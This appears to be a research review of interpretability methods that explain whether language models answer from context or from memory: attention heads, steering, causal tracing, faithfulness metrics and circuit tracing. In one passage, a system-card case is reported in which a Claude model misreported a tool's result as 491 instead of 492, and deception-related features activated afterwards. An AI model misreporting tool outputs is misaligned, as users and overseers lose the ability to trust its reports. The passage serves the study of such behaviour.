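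Simpler alternatives to SAEs have weaknesses of their own. *TRAIL-UKB* (2026) compared several on a transformer that predicts the course of patients' diseases. One method simply kept the entries of the hidden vector that exceeded a threshold. Explicit rules described these entries better than the SAE's features (median scores of 0.751 and 0.699), but the entries failed to reproduce 81% of the variance in the vectors. Another method learned a dictionary that left only 7.5% of the variance unexplained, but rules described its features much less well (0.300). The study concludes that the SAE offered the best balance between the two measures. Its model does not process language, so the result is only indirect evidence about features for context and memory.

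Activating a dozen directions through feature steering reliably makes Gemma follow the text, but it is much less certain that Gemma itself uses those directions to represent the choice between the text and its memory.

### Heads, directions and features on the Poland prompt

Studying individual attention heads gives the most concrete explanation of why a model answers London or Warsaw. In GPT-2 small, for instance, head L10H7 attends to the contradicting word and lowers that word's score by about one point. This doesn't explain why the same head might act strongly on one prompt and weakly on another.

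In Llama 3.1, the value along the direction u at the end of the prompt could indicate whether the later layers are about to load an answer from memory or from context. It doesn't identify the cities involved, since the same two settings work for every country and for other kinds of fact. To predict "London", one would still need the heads that find it. The value also doesn't explain what led earlier layers to set it.

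Features could in principle break that value down further, for example by showing whether the model responds to a claim's repetition or its fluency. So far, researchers have mostly selected features by their effect on the answer, without establishing what each one represents. Zhang and colleagues did trace how some features work, and found that strengthening a key feature in layer 28 of Gemma made most heads in a later layer attend more to the answer in the passage. On the Poland prompt, copying heads would then copy more from "London".

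Li and colleagues found heads in Gemma-2b whose removal had opposite effects after one false sentence and after a whole paragraph, and designed JuICE to handle such changes. A head might appear to change roles because an earlier layer has set a different value along a direction that the head reads. To test this, an experimenter could gradually shift that value from its memory setting to its context setting on one fixed prompt, and record how much each late head adds to London, the answer in the context, and to Warsaw, the answer from memory. If only the heads that copy London responded, the direction would control just the strength of copying. If the heads that supply Warsaw also weakened, it would be closer to a switch between sources.

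## Whether controlling a model's choice explains it

Setting one value inside Llama 3.1 can make it answer from the context or from memory, but that does not explain why an untouched model answers "London" to the Poland prompt. A good explanation of that answer would do four things:

- It would name the source, here the opening sentence.
- It would identify the components that settled the choice, meaning those without which the model would have answered differently.
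- It would predict the answer to a changed prompt before anyone ran the model, for instance if the false sentence appeared twice.
- It would hold for facts and wordings that the researchers did not use to find it.

Existing methods address different requirements on this list. Probes can identify the source of an answer, but Boer and colleagues argue that training them on conflicts confuses which source produced the answer with how the model resolved the disagreement. Their own probe identifies only the source. Studies of heads address the second requirement. The test of suppression heads on true statements meets the third, because the researchers could work out the expected result in advance. The fourth has been difficult to meet because many heads matter less, or differently, on new prompts and subjects.

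### The argument from control

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) describes the reasoning behind many interpretability studies. Researchers use a heuristic to pick a location in the model, edit the internal values there, and check whether the behaviour changes as expected. If it does, they take this as evidence that the location is responsible for the behaviour.

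The argument is stronger than one from correlation alone, but it assumes that an edit elsewhere would not have worked equally well. In Llama 3 8B, researchers have moved answers towards the context by strengthening a few neurons (IRCAN), changing the outputs of up to 20 heads (JuICE) and editing sparse features in four layers (SpARE). The success of these edits doesn't show whether they affect successive stages of one process or push the model towards the same answer in separate ways.

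Wang and Veitch tested the assumption on truthfulness, using Alpaca-7B and a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong. They used probes to select the 16 heads, out of 1,024, that best separated true answers from false ones. Adding a fixed vector to these heads made the model's answers clearly more truthful and informative than doing the same to random heads, which is the usual control.

The researchers then trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. Editing the 16 selected heads worked about as well as fine-tuning the whole model, but editing 16 random heads often worked just as well. They also tried editing 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time. Five of them matched full fine-tuning, though none of the five had scored highly with the probes.

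This result matters most for interventions that researchers train, such as the direction in Llama 3.1, because training may find an effective edit in many places. It matters less for experiments that zero a head's output, because zeroing only removes what the head was contributing and, unlike a trained edit, can't add anything new. Even so, later components may compensate for the missing output.

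### Where a fact is held and where to change it

The best place to change a fact may also differ from where the model stores it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared the two in GPT-J, using 652 facts that the model could complete correctly.

To find where the model held a fact, they used a form of activation patching called causal tracing. They added random noise to the vectors for the subject, so that the model lost the right answer, then restored the original feed-forward outputs in five neighbouring layers. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that returns:

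effect = (P_restored − P_noised) / (P_original − P_noised)

For example, the noise lowered the probability the model gave "Seattle" as the city of the Space Needle from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring some layers raised it to 0.462, the effect would be 0.5.

They then used the editing method ROME, which changes the weights of one feed-forward layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer. If facts are easiest to overwrite where the model stores them, edits should succeed most at layers with a large tracing effect. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

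Part of this result reflects how well ROME works. Its average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. The choice of layer then explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, which left more for tracing to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

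Hase and colleagues explain that many layers could store a given fact, and some happen to. An edit at one layer can override information that the model gathers at others. They argue that tracing shows where the information is during a run, while editing shows where a change would work. Their experiments used two older models and short English prompts that contained no conflict, but the distinction applies equally to the London and Warsaw example. A head that can make the model answer Warsaw may not be where the model stores Warsaw, and it may not have determined the original answer.

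### How many explanations fit

Even if researchers found a set of components that reproduced the model's choice perfectly, another set might do so too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined this possibility in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to search exhaustively.

Researchers trained networks to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. It could also check separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, then output 1 if either is true. Both methods give the same outputs, so finding out which one a network uses would require examining its internal steps.

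The researchers looked for explanations in two ways. In the circuit-first search, they listed every part of the network that could compute XOR on its own, then every consistent way to read its neurons as logic gates. In the algorithm-first search, they began with a formula for XOR and looked for neurons whose values matched its intermediate steps, including when the researchers changed those values. The table gives the number of explanations that passed each test perfectly.

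| Network | Circuit-first | Algorithm-first |
|---|---|---|
| One example, with three neurons in each hidden layer | 45,543 | 159 |
| Median with two neurons in each hidden layer | 38 | 8 |
| Median with five neurons in each hidden layer | 910,000 | 3,700 |

The 45,543 explanations come from 85 circuits, which average about 536 readings each. The medians leave out networks for which a search found nothing. No network had exactly one circuit-first explanation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one algorithm-first explanation.

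The circuit-first numbers are high partly because the test was lenient. A circuit passed if it gave the right outputs when run alone. Many of the circuits may also overlap, since the count can include both a circuit and a larger one that contains it. The algorithm-first test is stricter, but 159 explanations passed it in the example network, where the researchers tried only two formulas.

It is unclear how far the problem extends to language models. Networks had fewer valid explanations when they were trained on more logic gates at once, up to four. Language models learn far more tasks, so they might have fewer still. But larger networks had many more valid explanations, and a bigger network trained to recognise handwritten zeros and ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

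### Whether several accounts can be right

One practical reply is that if an explanation predicts the model's answers and lets people control them, it may not matter that other explanations would do so equally well. Méloux and colleagues interpret the dispute over "interpretability illusions" this way, suggesting that a direction with an unused part might misrepresent the mechanism and still be useful for prediction and control.

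Another reply is that accounts at different levels can all be true. "L10H7 lowers London's score" describes a head, and "the model sometimes avoids repeating the prompt" describes behaviour that the head contributes to. Physicists similarly use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which give the same predictions in different terms.

This does not resolve the XOR result, because Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared explanations of the same behaviour at the same level. It also cannot reconcile every account of the Poland prompt. Two retrieved answers cannot compete in the same run if a switch allows only one to be retrieved. Disabling the copying heads could help distinguish these two accounts.

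Méloux and colleagues suggest judging explanations by several criteria together and giving causal reasons for leaving components out. Choosing the smallest circuit would not be enough, because they see little reason to reject a very different explanation just for having one extra component.

### How the score depends on the test

Researchers often judge a circuit by its faithfulness, the extent to which it reproduces the full model's behaviour when they replace the output of everything else. One common score is

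faithfulness = 100 × LD_circuit / LD_model

where LD is the logit difference between the right and wrong answers. By this measure, *Interpretability in the Wild* reported 87% for its circuit for the names task in GPT-2 small.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, remeasured the same circuit using other reasonable methods. They replaced either whole components or single connections, used either average values or values from another prompt, and made the replacements either at every word or only where the circuit's description called for them. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. Seven earlier studies of various circuits had each used a different combination.

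A circuit's faithfulness score also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the model's. In an invented example with two prompts, the model's logit difference is 4 and the circuit's is 3 on the first, while the model's is 0.1 and the circuit's is 0.5 on the second. Averaging the logit differences before dividing gives a faithfulness of 85%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives 288%, because the second prompt alone scores 500%. In the real data, a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

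The instability is a particular problem for knowledge conflicts. When London and Warsaw have nearly equal logits, their difference is close to zero, so the percentage can become huge or change sign. On these prompts, a small contribution from one head could decide the answer. An average over thousands of prompts about capitals might look good while the explanation fails when the two logits are closest.

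### Planted falsehoods and retrieved documents

Most of the component studies place a false sentence before a question and score one answer word. Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024), in *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built a more realistic dataset called DRUID. It pairs 1,329 claims examined by human fact-checkers with passages from the web, giving 5,490 pairs. People judged whether each passage supported the claim, refuted it or did neither. Half of the passages the search system retrieved took no clear position or did not contain enough information.

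The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B to judge each claim without the passage, and counted a conflict if the passage pointed to the opposite verdict. They found conflicts for 97.41% of the supporting passages in CounterFact and 58.09% of those in DRUID. In ConflictQA, a dataset of mostly machine-written passages, they found conflicts for 71.16% of the refuting passages, so this figure is less comparable. The paper calls conflicts "rare in retrieved data", which seems too strong when more than half of the supporting passages conflicted with the model's verdict. The share among all passages must be lower, since so many took no position.

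The models also responded differently to real passages. In the synthetic datasets, a refuting passage often moved Llama and Pythia-6.9B *away* from the verdict it supported, but this rarely happened with DRUID. No single property of a real passage, such as its length or similarity to the claim, predicted its influence well. Passages from fact-checking sites had more influence, perhaps because they are direct and give several arguments. Hagström and colleagues therefore question whether components found with synthetic prompts play the same role in practice. But turning CounterFact's unfinished sentences into claims to verify did not change the mechanism they observed, so the task format alone may not be the problem.

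*CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested seven methods for changing how models use context, including PH3, which prunes memory or context heads. The passages were relevant and correct, relevant but in conflict with the model's memory, or irrelevant. Many methods scored better on CounterFact than on more realistic data, and most did not handle all three kinds of passage well. A method such as PH3 pushes the model towards one source, so pruning that helps the model accept a correct update could also make it follow an irrelevant passage.

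The type of fact matters too. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, summarises her group's work on both datasets and on DynamicQA, which separates facts that never change from those that change over time or are disputed. False passages about unchanging facts persuaded models more easily than passages about changing ones. The type of fact was a more consistent predictor than the subject's popularity. Models may therefore accept a false capital more readily than a new World Cup champion, although retrieval should update the second kind of fact. Experiments on capitals could be a poor guide to the components that resist such updates.

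### Circuit tracing in production models

Circuit tracing follows the steps between a prompt and an answer in more detail than a ranking of heads does. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then an Anthropic production model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They trained a transcoder, a substitute for the model's feed-forward layers that uses 30 million sparse features. For each prompt, they graphed how the active features influenced one another and the answer, then removed the minor connections. Finally, they changed groups of features in the original model to check the graph's predictions.

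In the graph of Claude's computation for the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", one path led from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the features for Texas with those for California, Claude answered "Sacramento". The graph also included a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the two-step and direct accounts of how Claude recalled the answer were both partly right.

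The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. It also takes the attention weights from the original run as given. This is a serious gap for knowledge conflicts, because explaining the Poland prompt requires explaining why a head attends to "London".

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a case closer to a knowledge conflict. A tool returned 492 as the answer to a maths problem whose correct answer was 491, and the model reported that the tool had returned 491. The graph contained two competing mechanisms. One attended to the tool's result and promoted an answer ending in 92. The model's output instead followed the other, which attended to an answer the model had already worked out while reading the question.

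After the model wrote "491", features related to deception became active. Anthropic concludes that the model made the substitution because it attended to the earlier calculation, not because it intended to deceive, but that it then registered the discrepancy. Anthropic identifies the source and the two competing routes, but only for one episode, and does not describe disabling either route to check that the answer would change.

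The model had calculated 491 from the prompt, so this was not a conflict between the prompt and a stored fact. Lindsey and colleagues did not trace such a conflict either. Their work and the system card show that circuit tracing can reveal competing routes in a production model, but they do not show how such a model chooses between London and Warsaw.

### Long answers, reasoning and access

The two sources are harder to separate in a long answer. A model might recall "Warsaw" in its first sentence, then copy the word from that sentence in its third. The second "Warsaw" is mechanically a context answer, although the fact came from memory. Reasoning models may do this many times before they reply, so explaining only the final word could miss the point at which the model chose its source.

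Some researchers have begun to trace reasoning in smaller units. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) builds a separate graph for each reasoning step. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces selected words and combines the results into a graph for each sentence. Such graphs might show the step at which a false document first affected the reasoning if they were applied to a conflict between memory and context.

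All of this requires access to the model's internal values. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes an open-source program for circuit tracing and a website, Neuronpedia, that offers graphs for selected models. Outside researchers cannot make such graphs for a model they can reach only through its developer's interface. They also cannot use a pruning method such as PH3 to remove heads from GPT-4.1, which *CUB* includes, because they lack access to its internals.

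### Models with a known right answer

Nobody knows the true mechanism inside an ordinary language model, so researchers cannot check an explanation against it. Miller and colleagues used tiny transformers that a program called Tracr compiled from written instructions, without any training. One of these transformers calculates what share of the characters so far are "x". The experimenters know the instructions, so they know what each part does.

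Even here, the right circuit depended on how connections were tested. One connection carries information about each character's position, which is the same for every input. It seems unnecessary when its value is replaced with one from another input, because nothing changes, but essential when its value is set to zero, because the information is lost. An earlier evaluation counted this connection as part of the right circuit but used search methods based on replacement, so the methods appeared to fail. When Miller and colleagues used the same test to define the circuit and to search for it, all three methods they tried recovered it perfectly.

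When a model is trained on controlled data, the experimenter knows what the training text contained, but not how the network learned to use it. Liao and Liang's small transformers reached near-perfect scores by different rules, so an explanation of one trained model may be wrong for another with the same design, data and score. Pham and colleagues used invented biographies, so they knew exactly which two facts were in conflict, but they found no set of heads that reliably determined the model's choice across people.

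Testing features on new cases is a further check that doesn't require knowing the mechanism. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) identifies features involved in the memory operations of AI agents, then tests them on the 30% of cases it set aside. It removes the ten most important features or amplifies them fivefold, and compares the effect with that of editing random features from the same layers. Using set-aside cases guards against features that work only on the examples used to find them. However, Wang and Veitch's results suggest that the random features might do better with an edit designed for them.

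Compiled models could provide a stricter test for knowledge conflicts. Researchers could build one model that uses a contest and another that uses an early switch, with both giving identical answers to every prompt. A method that could not tell the two models apart could not show which mechanism an ordinary language model uses.
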